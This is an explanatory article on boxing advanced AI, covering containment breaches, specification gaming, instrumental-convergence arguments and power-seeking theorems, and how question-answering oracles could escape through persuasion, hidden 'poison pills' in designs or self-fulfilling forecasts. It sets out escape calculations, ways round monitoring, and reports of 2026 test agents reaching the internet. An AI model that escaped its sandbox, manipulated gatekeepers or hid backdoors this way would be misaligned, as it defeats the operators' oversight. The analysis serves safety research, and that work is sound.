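# Boxing advanced AI: incentives to escape and the limits of containment

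## What it means to box an AI, and what counts as a breach

Boxing an AI means running it in an environment that lets it affect the outside world only through a few chosen, restricted channels. Writers on AI safety proposed it as a precaution against systems that are more intelligent than their operators and whose aims nobody can check with confidence. AI companies today use a simpler software version to test their models and run the code those models write.

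Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model can repair faulty software. An engineer loads the model onto a computer with no network connection, along with a broken program and automatic checks that award a point for every successful repair. The model can edit and run the program, and it can write text to a screen, where the engineer reads it and types a reply. The company intends nothing else to pass in or out.

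The sealed computer is the *box*. A box made of software is a *sandbox*. *Containment* is the set of measures that keep the model inside: the missing network connection, the software limits, and the rules the engineer follows. A *channel* is any route by which information or influence passes between the box and the outside. The company chose the text screen as a channel, but others can be unintended. A computer's circuits can give off radio waves, so designs for strict boxes include a metal cage to block them. If the engineer can connect the computer to the network, she is a *gatekeeper*, a person who talks to the boxed AI and can release it.

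An *oracle* is an AI restricted to answering questions. The model in the example is not an oracle because it edits and runs programs, but it would be one if it had only the text screen. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) describes an oracle as a confined AI that has no physical manipulators and communicates with people only through text messages, and gives "AI-in-a-box" as another common name for it. But "oracle" describes the work an AI does, while "box" describes the environment it runs in, so a coding agent can be boxed, and a question-answering service on the open internet is barely boxed. Armstrong favours oracles partly because people who agree on little else could agree that a safe one stays confined and answers accurately. A safe autonomous AI would need to share most of its makers' values, which differ from group to group.

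Boxes matter especially during testing. A developer would want to test a human-level system before using it, but *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) warns that the tests could be unsafe, because the system might have an incentive to tamper with the test environment or manipulate its operators. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) then proposed guidelines for container software, meant to let researchers study an agent while guarding against information leaks, manipulation of staff and cyberattacks from inside the container.

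### From confined programs to confined minds

The technical problem is older than the worry about AI. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to run an untrusted program so that it can pass the data it handles only to the user who called it. He pointed out that a program can leak information through features of a computer that were not designed for communication. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, argued in 1993 that confining a superhuman mind is impractical. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI in text-chat games against people who played its gatekeeper. The philosopher David Chalmers discussed in 2010 whether a "leakproof" singularity is possible, that is, whether people could keep a runaway growth of machine intelligence inside a closed environment. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*,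 tried to turn Chalmers's question into a formal confinement problem and proposed a protocol that he said "might delay" harm. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, considered an AI that acts only by answering questions and found considerable difficulties even there. Today's laboratories began using sandboxes because a model that writes and runs code needs somewhere to run it. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in sandboxes reached the internet.

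### Limiting what an AI can do and shaping what it aims at

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave boxing its usual place among safety measures in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He starts from what economists call the principal–agent problem, which arises when one party acts for another, has different interests and knows things the other cannot see. Danaher, summarising the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives the example of a buyer who hires someone to view houses and cannot tell how many that person really visited. Bostrom finds two such problems in building an advanced AI. The first is the familiar one of sponsors getting engineers to do what the sponsors want. The second, which he calls the control problem, is getting the AI to do what the engineers want.

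Bostrom divides his remedies into *capability control*, which limits what an AI can do, and *motivation selection*, which shapes what it aims at. Boxing is a form of capability control. It can be physical, taking away things like robotic arms and radio contact, or informational, restricting what the AI can learn and say. Capability control also includes stunting and tripwires. In the software test, stunting would mean giving the model slow hardware, little memory or a narrow diet of data. A tripwire would be a detector that shuts the test down when the model tries to open a connection or when its abilities exceed a set level.

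Motivation selection covers four approaches. Engineers can write down the rules or goals they want (direct specification), or give the system aims so modest that the outside world hardly matters to it (domesticity). They can also give it a procedure for working out what it ought to value (Bostrom's "indirect normativity"), or start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and make it more capable (his "augmentation").

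Capability control also includes incentive methods, though Danaher finds the label confusing because arranging rewards looks a lot like working on motives. Bostrom's example is an AI that values only secret strings of numbers, which its operators made beforehand and hand out one at a time. The first string supplies 99% of all the satisfaction the AI could ever have, the second 99% of what remains, and so on. Everything after the next string is therefore worth at most a hundredth of what the AI still has to gain. If misbehaving carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next string and cooperating brings that risk below 1%, the AI does better to cooperate than to attempt a long plan to seize the whole supply. The operators control which actions serve the AI's final goal, but they leave the goal itself unchanged. Bostrom doubts that this is enough, partly because the AI might come to distrust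 the operators and take precautions against them.

A box, by contrast, changes neither the AI's goal nor its calculation. It only leaves an AI that would do harm if it were free with fewer means of doing so. That is a reason to combine capability control with motivational control, and Armstrong proposes adding motivational controls on top of the box. He also expected most future progress to come from motivational control, because people "probably already have a good idea" of how to do capability control. That judgement is harder to share after the events of 2026.

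### Four cases

A *containment breach* occurs when an AI gains influence outside its box through a route its operators did not authorize. The AI need not cause harm or intend to escape. Other descriptions are narrower. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes an agent that disables or circumvents the measures meant to limit its scope. In Armstrong's description of the role-play games, being let "out of the box" means getting full access to the outside world. Varying the software test shows how these descriptions differ.

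**The AI breaks a barrier.** The model finds a flaw in the software that seals its computer and uses the flaw to reach another machine in the company. This meets both conditions for a breach, even if the model does no damage there and the engineer notices within a minute. If the flaw leads only into a second sealed layer, one barrier has failed, but no breach has occurred because the model has no influence outside yet.

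**An operator releases the model.** When the company finishes its tests, follows its own procedure and puts the model on sale, the model gains a great deal of influence, but this is deployment, not a breach, because its operators chose it. If the model instead persuades the engineer to connect it during the test, against the company's instructions, that is a breach. The operators as a body did not consent, even though one of them did and the barriers held until that person opened them.

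The definition is harder to apply when a gatekeeper has full authority to release the AI. Read literally, it would make any release she chose a sanctioned one, so a sufficiently persuasive AI could never commit a breach. It seems better to ask what the operators had decided before the conversation began. They opened the text channel for reports on software, and a permission that the AI obtained by persuading them through that channel should not count as theirs. Bloom and Multicore draw roughly the same boundary in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, which lists preventing the AI from convincing people to let it out as one of two challenges for boxing. Some releases will still be hard to classify, such as one based partly on independent test results and partly on the AI's own pleading.

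**A barrier was missing by mistake.** The engineer believes that the computer has no network connection, but it does. The model needs a software library, finds the connection and changes something on an outside server while getting the library. The model broke nothing and deceived nobody, and perhaps it had no sign that the network was off limits. This is still a breach, because the company never chose to allow that channel. The wording in Leike and colleagues would probably exclude the case, as there was no working measure to get around. The broader sense is more useful to the people who run boxes, since the effect on the outside server is the same whether or not the model got around a barrier. But calling something a breach in this sense implies nothing about the AI's motives, so anyone who wants to judge them needs separate evidence. If the model never uses the open connection, the containment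 has a flaw but no breach has occurred.

**Someone carries an answer out and acts on it.** The engineer reads a proposed repair, takes it upstairs and installs it in the company's product. This is not a breach, even if the repair is bad and customers lose their data, because the AI has influenced the world through the channel the company set up for that purpose. It is a breach if the repair contains hidden code that gives the model control of the machines it runs on, because the company agreed only to receive a repair.

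Advice that opens no new route but still steers its reader toward the AI's ends falls between these two. Armstrong points out that limiting an oracle to "yes", "no" or "undetermined" slows an attempt to win people over but does not prevent manipulation through the content of the answers. Under the definition, such an answer leaves containment intact. If "breach" covered it, every influential answer could count as one and the box would have no permitted use, so it is cleaner to accept that an AI can do harm while fully contained.

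### Escape as a specification problem

A model trained to repair software might leave its box without being hostile or wanting freedom. The engineers want it to repair the program by working on it inside the box, but the automatic checks award points for repairs. If a machine elsewhere in the company holds a finished version of the program, copying it earns the same points as doing the work.

Leike and colleagues list containment breach among the design specification problems, in which an agent's incentives differ from the objectives its user intends. The list also includes resisting an off-switch and cheating when no supervisor is present. They say only that the agent "might have an incentive" to get around the measures that confine it.

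In 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind distinguished three kinds of specification. The *ideal specification* is a perfect description of what the designers want. The *design specification* is the objective they actually state, such as a reward function, which assigns points during training. The *revealed specification* is the objective one would infer from the system's behaviour. In the software test, the ideal specification is "repair the program and stay inside", while the design specification is "collect points for repairs". An agent that leaves to fetch the answers has followed the design specification, which is at fault because it omits the requirement to stay inside. If the engineers subtracted points for leaving and the trained model left anyway, the revealed specification would differ from the design specification.

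*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small test worlds that make the first kind of gap measurable. Each has a reward function, which the agent sees, and a hidden performance function, which captures what the designers want. Leike and colleagues call a difference between the two a specification problem. Their off-switch world has the same structure as an escape from a box, with a safeguard between the agent and its reward, though none of the problems they list is such an escape. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step, for at most 100 steps. The direct path crosses a cell that, half the time, holds the agent in place until the end. A button off to the side disables this mechanism, but using it means a longer walk.

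If the direct path takes *d* steps, the agent ends with 50 − *d* points when nothing stops it and −100 when the cell holds it, an average of −25 − *d*/2. If the way past the button takes *m* steps, the agent ends with 50 − *m* every time. Disabling the safeguard therefore earns more on average whenever *m* is less than 75 + *d*/2, and on this small grid the detour is much shorter than that. The performance function counts only runs without an interruption, so by that measure the detour wastes steps and gains nothing. In the specification problems, the two learning agents that Leike and colleagues trained became good at collecting visible reward but did poorly on the hidden measure. Leike and colleagues expected this, since neither agent had any mechanism for handling a goal it could not observe.

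Designers could add a penalty for leaving the box, but they can apply it only to breaches they detect. Another of the gridworlds shows why this is a problem. Its agent is punished for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the runs, and the agent can see when. The reward function therefore favours avoiding the shortcut under supervision and taking it otherwise. A penalty for detected breaches would likewise punish the AI for getting caught rather than for leaving.

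The rule "stay in the box" is also hard to state, because a programmer has to define what must stay inside. Armstrong notes that the definition would have to include the system itself, any copy of its code, copies with slight changes, other code that behaves in a similar way, and any collection of subprograms that together amount to the same thing. Leike and colleagues propose learning the reward function from people's feedback instead of writing all this out. The learned function would come to penalize a breach because the people giving feedback would object to one. They assume that a system can learn users' intentions accurately enough, and they do not promise that the plan will work.

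Reward specification explains why a model would try to escape, but whether it can is a matter of computer security. A model with a badly chosen reward stays in the box if the containment is secure and it cannot persuade anyone to let it out. A reward that counts only the task gives no value to staying contained, so an agent that maximises it leaves whenever something outside would raise its score by enough to justify the effort of reaching it, and otherwise stays.

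## Why a goal-directed system may have reason to leave

Whether anything outside a box would raise an agent's score depends on the agent's goal, which the people who run the box may not know exactly. Some AI researchers and philosophers have argued that an agent with almost any goal would have an *instrumental reason* to leave, meaning that leaving would help it reach something else it values. They argue that this is because resources and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal.

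Applied to a box, the argument has five premises:

1. The system pursues a goal.
2. More resources, more time or less interference would serve that goal.
3. Some of these things lie outside the box.
4. The system knows that they do.
5. The chance and cost of failure do not outweigh the gain.

The model in the software test could meet all five. It earns points for repairs, and it would make more repairs on a faster machine, or if the engineer did not end the test at six o'clock. There are faster machines in the next room, and the model can infer that they exist from the descriptions of data centres in its training data. If it finds a way out that will probably work, and a failed attempt would do little to set back its goal, then leaving serves that goal better than staying.

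### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) made the general version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. He held that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm, because any sufficiently advanced system will have certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These drives include self-improvement, self-protection, and the acquisition and efficient use of resources.

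Bostrom combined two theses in 2012. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that intelligence and final goals are independent, so a very intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some instrumental goals would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. A box obstructs all of these, though Bostrom does not list escape among them. It caps the agent's computing power, keeps the world's resources out of reach, and lets the operators retrain the agent or switch it off.

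Even a purely intellectual goal could give a system a reason to escape. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computers to give itself the best chance of proving a mathematical conjecture. Turner (2022) retells the story in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* to show that such a machine could know that people would object but give their objection no weight in its search for the best plan.

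Bostrom's thesis infers that an agent will probably pursue something from the fact that it would be useful to have. The philosopher Gallow rejects that inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. He writes that being a billionaire might help him with his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. Similarly, an agent can be better off outside a box and still have no reason to try to escape. Whether it has a reason depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed and what the agent stands to gain or lose.

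### When an attempt is worth the risk

Let V(out) be the value to the agent of getting out, V(caught) the value of trying and failing, and V(stay) the value of not trying, all measured by the agent's own goal. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance of success. An agent that maximises expected value prefers to attempt an escape when

*p* × V(out) + (1 − *p*) × V(caught) > V(stay).

Suppose an agent values getting out at 100, staying at 10, and being caught at 0, because the operators would then shut it down. If an escape attempt succeeds with probability *p*, its expected value is 100*p*, so the agent should try when it thinks *p* is above 0.1. In general, the threshold is (V(stay) − V(caught)) / (V(out) − V(caught)), and operators can move it by changing any of the three values.

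| Case | V(out) | V(caught) | V(stay) | An attempt pays when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Capture is worse | 100 | −100 | 10 | 0.55 |
| Staying is better | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0.60 |
| The outside is worth no more than the inside | 10 | 0 | 10 | never |

Operators can also lower *p* with stronger barriers, without changing the threshold. A strong barrier stops an agent that tries to escape, whatever the agent believes about it, but it discourages an attempt only if the agent knows how strong it is, so an overconfident agent will try and fail. The other measures work only by changing the agent's calculation, so they do nothing against an agent that calculates badly or whose values the operators have misjudged.

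Capture can be made worse only for an agent that has something to lose. If the operators are going to delete the model when the test ends, it loses only an hour's work by being caught an hour early, so V(caught) is nearly as high as V(stay) and the threshold falls almost to zero. Bostrom's secret strings of numbers raise V(stay) instead. Boxed Myopic AI, a design for an agent that values nothing after its current episode, is meant to make being outside worth no more to the agent than staying inside.

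V(out) has to include everything the agent cares about, which is one reason an agent may not pursue something useful. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) says that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Under the rule, even a successful robbery is worth little to him. An agent that minded breaking its operators' rules would likewise place a low value on being out, however much computing power it could get there.

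The rule counts every failed attempt as a capture. If the operators notice only half of the failures, and an unnoticed failure leaves the agent with its original 10, then a failure is worth 5 on average. The threshold drops from 0.1 to 5/95, or about 0.05. If the operators notice none of the failures, any chance of success justifies an attempt, and the agent can keep trying. Monitoring therefore weakens the incentive to escape even when it cannot physically stop an attempt.

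### How many goals favour leaving

The rule applies to an agent whose values are known, but Omohundro and Bostrom made a claim about most goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) was the first general mathematical treatment of that claim.

An agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one inside the box and three outside, and moving does not reduce its reward. Each state yields its own reward for as long as the agent is there. An observer who doesn't know the agent's goal treats the four rewards as independent draws from one continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best state is outside with probability 3/4. With nine states outside and one inside, the probability would be 9/10.

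Turner and colleagues do not assume independent draws. They work with *Markov decision processes*, models made up of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for each state. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. Four different rewards can be arranged in 24 ways. The highest reward falls on the inside state in 6 arrangements and on an outside state in 18, so the proportion is again 3/4, whatever the four numbers are. Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions as at least half of the arrangements. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises that bound to three-quarters for an environment with one shutdown state and three other states in which the agent can remain.

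Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state *s* is

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

Here V\* is the total reward that the best policy collects starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward of *s* itself, and E is the average over the reward functions under consideration. The discount rate γ sets the weight given to later rewards. Near 0 only the next step matters, and near 1 distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the reward the agent already has, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay in its current state or move to one neighbouring state and stay there, the current state has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

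Turner and colleagues prove that agents which maximise their average reward over unlimited time tend not to end up in any one state. Since an agent cannot leave a shutdown state, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which it is usually best not to die immediately, even under reward functions that do not resemble the game's score.

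A box resembles shutdown only if staying in it is permanent. The theorem concerns where an agent finally settles, and Turner and colleagues point out that a robot may well pause in a spot where it tends not to stay for good. An agent that could leave next week loses almost nothing by remaining in its box today, so the theorem gives no reason to expect an early attempt. Operators can therefore learn little about such an agent from its good behaviour in the first week of a test.

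### What the theorems assume

The results cover agents with optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe fully. They also give every rearrangement of the rewards the same weight, and the shutdown result requires an agent that discounts the future little or not at all. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the next state's reward, so the options available after that don't affect its choice. Turner and colleagues expect their conclusions to carry over to less idealised cases, but they acknowledge that even superhuman systems rarely have optimal policies and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

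The toy case also leaves out the risk of failure, which greatly reduces the share of goals that give the agent reason to leave. Suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and capture is worth 0. The agent tries to leave when the chance of success, *p*, times the best outside reward exceeds the inside reward. The best of three outside rewards averages 3/4, so the agent tries to leave for a share of goals equal to 0.75*p*. At *p* = 0.1 that is 7.5% of goals, compared with 75% when leaving is free and certain to succeed. Adding more outside states can raise the share to at most 10% at this *p*, because no reward exceeds 1.

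That low figure depends on the even spread. Cubing all the rewards makes most states nearly worthless and leaves a few valuable. The order of the states does not change, so three-quarters of goals still favour the outside when leaving carries no risk, but the share that favours an attempt at *p* = 0.1 rises to about 35%. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers this kind of calculation, with a small chance of success and a severe penalty for failure, the most interesting one still to do. He says the difficulty is to justify a particular distribution over the goals a real agent might have.

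Thorstad doubts that counting states is informative. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states. An agent there does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and can move freely between states but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Agents might really do so, which would give designers an easy remedy. Or a sophisticated agent might notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly, in which case the number of states would be a poor guide to what it will do. Thorstad is more sympathetic to the second view.

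A box version of Dreamland would be a sealed computer with ten thousand empty folders, where the model can settle in whichever it likes. If we count states, most goals would then favour staying in the box. But no engineer would rely on the folders to contain the model, because the outside has processors, money, information and people, which are useful in ways that empty folders are not. The case for leaving therefore rests on these facts about the world, as it did in Omohundro's informal version, and the theorems add less to it than one might expect from the figure of 3/4.

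Thorstad also objects to judging how likely an agent is to act badly by counting the ways its rewards could be rearranged. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would describe someone who would rather rob her, but that hardly means he is not such a person only by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more arrangements that favour a crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit one. A trained AI likewise gets its values from a process that heavily favours some arrangements over others.

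Turner's thesis answers part of this criticism by extending the results from optimal agents to a wide range of "retargetable" procedures, whose outcome changes with their settings. He argues that useful training processes are often of this kind. The proportion of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the power at stake. The results therefore depend much less on the assumption of perfect optimality. But developers do not choose settings at random, and the extension does not establish which ones they will choose or what values will result.

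### What remains if goals are random

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that the desires of a superintelligent agent called Sia are a random sample from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two acts, her desires are equally likely to favour either one. If Sia had only to choose between leaving and staying, with nothing to decide afterwards, the odds would therefore be even. The probability of leaving was 3/4 in the toy case only because the door led to three different destinations.

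Gallow finds three biases, and they do not all favour escape from a box. Sia, Gallow's hypothetical agent, tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, which probably counts against an escape whose outcome she cannot foresee. She also tends to favour acts that allow more choices later, which counts in favour of leaving. For example, if she can take a prize today and end the game, or wait and choose from several prizes later, she will probably wait, because today's prize would have to beat every later one.

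An agent may risk its survival to gain more choices, however, as Gallow shows with a game of Russian roulette. In each round Sia, an agent with random desires, can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play, with a one-in-six chance of dying and the same choice again if she survives. If she picks a whole plan at the start and keeps to it, she is much more likely to begin by playing. This undermines the idea that random desires lead to self-preservation, but it is not reassuring about containment, because a dangerous escape attempt has the same structure as a round of roulette. It may end the agent, and it opens up further choices if it does not.

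The last of Gallow's biases is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or accept new desires that will certainly make her choose *a*. If she cares only about which of the two she gets, half of her possible desires make her indifferent and the other half make her want to keep them, so refusing the change never leaves her worse off. Operators often retrain the models they test. If a model expects them to replace its goal, staying will do little for its current one.

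*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Instrumental rationality requires taking the means to the goals one has, and an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so the requirement no longer applies to that goal. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader replied that AIs may well come to judge future states by their present values, roughly as people do. For such an agent, retraining would be a loss, and the incentive to avoid it would come from the agent's particular values. Developers have to study a given model to find out whether it has such values.

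Tarsney defends a more limited version of the convergence thesis against both Gallow and Thorstad. He describes an agent's position by the set of *lotteries* (probability distributions over final outcomes) open to it. One position is more powerful than another if it offers every lottery the other does and some more. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position, since it can only gain from the extra lotteries. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, nearly every agent that cares about outcomes at all will choose the more powerful position, and will accept a small enough risk of something bad to reach it.

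Survival usually fits this pattern, because a living agent can do nothing, with the same result as if it had died. Leaving a box fits only if the agent can do everything outside that it could do inside. The escaped software model could still repair programs, but it could no longer collect the points awarded only by the checks inside the box, and it might have lost the engineer's cooperation. In that case, neither set of lotteries contains the other. Tarsney says that real choices will rarely if ever meet his conditions, because most choices involve trade-offs.

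He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose. With four possible outcomes, for example, one position might let an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A second might let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. Which position is more useful depends on what the agent wants. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 expects 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0 expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second.

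The uncertainty shrinks when a system could gain something close to *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Tarsney concludes that most agents that maximise expected value would find this tempting, unless their prospects without it were already very good or seeking it had very serious downsides. These exceptions correspond to a high V(stay) and a low V(caught). He thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence in a world where many strong parties keep each other in check. A model that could expect to outmanoeuvre every human institution after escaping would therefore have a much stronger reason to leave than one that would end up on a single rented server with its former operators looking for it.

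### The premises and trained systems

AI systems differ in how far they pursue goals. Tarsney observes that a language model on its own is not especially agentic, but that developers can embed it in software that plans towards a user's objective and carries out the plan. The resulting agent need not maximise any fixed quantity, and he is sceptical of the argument that sufficient training must produce one that does. Its goal may also differ from the reward its designers wrote. Thorstad cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys but, in places with many keys, collected them and ignored the chests. The decision rule uses the values the agent has acquired, which operators cannot simply read off the reward function.

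Some goals gain little from extra resources. Gallow's example is an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Building up technology and hoarding resources would just delay the delivery. Another example, from LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, is the goal of using as few resources as possible. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The decision rule assumes one such account, in which an act promotes a goal by raising its expected value. On this account, an agent with a bounded task may have almost nothing to gain by escaping. If it can get 99 of a possible 100 by staying and 0 if caught, escape is worth attempting only if the chance of success is above 99%.

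But this protection disappears when the agent cannot finish the task inside the box. If the software model needs a library that nobody put on the sealed computer, it gains nothing by staying and is no worse off if caught, so any chance of success is enough reason to try to escape. Even a modest goal can therefore give an agent a strong incentive to leave if the operators have set it an impossible test, perhaps without realising it.

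Short horizons can also weaken the incentive to escape. If an agent discounts by a factor of 0.9 at each step, a gain of 100 that arrives 22 steps from now is worth slightly less than 10 today, so an agent that can have 10 immediately should stay even if escape is certain to succeed. The discount makes little difference if the gain is a finished repair on the next machine, one step away.

A goal can also include staying put, or an agent can be averse to seeking power in itself. Tarsney accepts that a strong enough aversion would override any instrumental reason to seek power. He adds that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so the overall tendency towards power might survive. Developers, however, can train an agent to have the aversion, though how well this works has to be tested by experiment.

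Thorstad is fairly optimistic about this. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that it understood the instruction as a person would, but weaker evidence about what an agent will do in the middle of a long task, when a way past a barrier looks like one more technical step. The agents that left their test environments in 2026 provide more direct evidence about that.

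To plan to leave, the system must also know that it is in a box and that something useful lies outside. A system that doesn't know this may find out, because learning about its surroundings is useful too. Tarsney treats free information as a form of power. It never reduces an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore it and act as before. A capable agent with a difficult task therefore has some reason to find out what its computer is connected to, well before it has any reason to leave.

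Much of the philosophical dispute is about a stronger claim than the one that matters for containment. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that certain things would help agents reach their goals, that many agents are likely to pursue those things, and that they are likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He mainly criticizes the third. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue similarly that nation-states may seek power without wanting to obliterate every competitor, because they may also care at least modestly about people in other countries. Even if these arguments are right, an agent can still have reason to leave a sandbox. It may need only one file from another computer, and its concern for human welfare will stop it only if it sees that taking the file would harm someone.

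A system doesn't need to reason through the five premises to leave. Turner describes a possible future in which training gives agents objectives such as staying alive and gaining resources because acting on them improved performance on the training tasks. A coding agent that had often succeeded by getting round permission errors could, in the same way, acquire the more ordinary habit of getting round them. It might then treat the boundary of its sandbox as another permission error and try to get round it, without comparing the value of being outside with the value of staying.

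## How a question-answering system could get out through its answers

Unlike a coding agent, which can run into the edge of its sandbox by editing files or running programs, an oracle only answers questions. If the walls and software around it have no flaws, its answers are the only things that leave the box, and they can affect the outside world only through the people who read them.

People ask questions because they plan to act on the answers. A bank that asks an oracle which loans to make will probably make them, so the oracle can influence the bank's lending through its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a perfect box and find that this problem remains. They think weak manipulative oracles already exist, in the form of news programs that pick stories to reinforce what a user believes.

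### A model of escape by answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke reduce the situation to one choice. Someone has just asked a question, and the oracle must pick one output from the list *o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₙ, *e*. Any of the outputs *o*₁ to *o*ₙ ends the exchange with the oracle still in its box. The output *e* eventually leads to its release. Escape brings the highest reward the oracle can get, and everything else brings less:

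R(*e*) > R(*o*ᵢ) for every *i*.

An oracle that maximises reward therefore picks *e*, whatever the question was. The model does not specify the form of *e*, which could be a plea, a blueprint or a single number.

The model is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that some output would release the oracle, that the oracle is intelligent enough to find it, and that the oracle values escape above everything else. Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that nobody knows how powerful AI will become, how easily answers can manipulate people or how careful users will be. They reason that a design safe in the hardest case will also be safe in easier ones.

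It is easier to believe that an output that would release an oracle exists than that the oracle could find it. There are 27¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of 1,000 characters using 26 letters and a space, a number with more than 1,400 digits. Surely one of them would get some engineer to plug in a cable. To find it, the oracle would have to predict how a particular reader will react to a text she has never seen, perhaps without any practice attempts. The model assumes the oracle can do this, so it can't be used to estimate how likely an escape is. It is useful for setting a standard that a safe design should meet.

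We can relax these assumptions by applying the decision rule for escape attempts. Suppose release is worth 1 to the oracle, an honest answer earns *r*, and a manipulative answer succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise earns nothing. The oracle then manipulates only if *p* is greater than *r*. If it can earn 0.9 by answering honestly, it must be more than 90% sure that manipulation will succeed. If it cannot answer the question, it has almost nothing to lose by attempting manipulation, like an agent set an impossible task.

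That protection depends on the oracle having to choose between answering well and manipulating. If one output does both, a failed manipulation still earns *r*, so the expected reward is *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*, which is greater than *r* whenever *p* is above 0 and *r* is below 1. An oracle with several good answers would then give the one most likely to get it released, even if the chance was tiny.

### Persuasion and hidden effects

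The most obvious way for a system to get out through its answers is to persuade the reader to open the box. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention bribery, blackmail and pretended benevolence. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong argues that unselfish gatekeepers are vulnerable too, because an advanced oracle could offer them a world without poverty or disease. It could also exploit rivalries, for instance by telling one laboratory that another is about to release its own system.

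Developers might teach an oracle these skills without intending to. If people reward the answers they like, the system learns which wording wins approval, and Armstrong expects it to build a detailed model of those people. The AI-box role-play games were an early attempt to get evidence on whether such skill could overcome a careful gatekeeper.

A gatekeeper who refuses every request for release may still help an oracle escape by building something it designed. Suppose a company asks for a faster computer chip. Its engineers can confirm that the chip is fast and computes correctly, but they cannot trace the purpose of each of its billions of transistors. A small group of transistors might do something else when a certain signal arrives. Armstrong calls such hidden features "poison pills". The engineers never decide whether to release the oracle, so advice about resisting persuasion does not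 help them. The oracle also earns the full reward it would get for an honest design, because the chip really is faster.

The danger of using an oracle's designs depends on whether people can check designs they could not have invented. Often they can. A mathematician may be able to follow every step of a proof she would never have found, and a computer can check a fully formal one. A chip or an economic policy is harder to check, because a test shows only how it behaves in the conditions the testers thought of. Operators could insist on designs simple enough for people to understand, but they would give up some of the performance that made the oracle worth consulting.

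An oracle could also gain power without hiding anything or leaving its box. If hospitals and power companies come to rely on its advice, people may not dare to turn it off, whatever it does.

### Forecasts that come true because people read them

A forecast can do harm even if the oracle that makes it has no interest in escaping. Imagine an oracle publishes the probability of a bank run, in which so many depositors withdraw their money at once that the bank cannot pay. If it publishes 5%, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 5%. If it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw their savings and the chance rises to 99%. Either forecast would be accurate because of how depositors respond to it.

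Suppose the oracle's developers score it by the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0, so that a lower score is better. The average penalties are:

- for publishing 5%: 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475
- for publishing 99%: 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099

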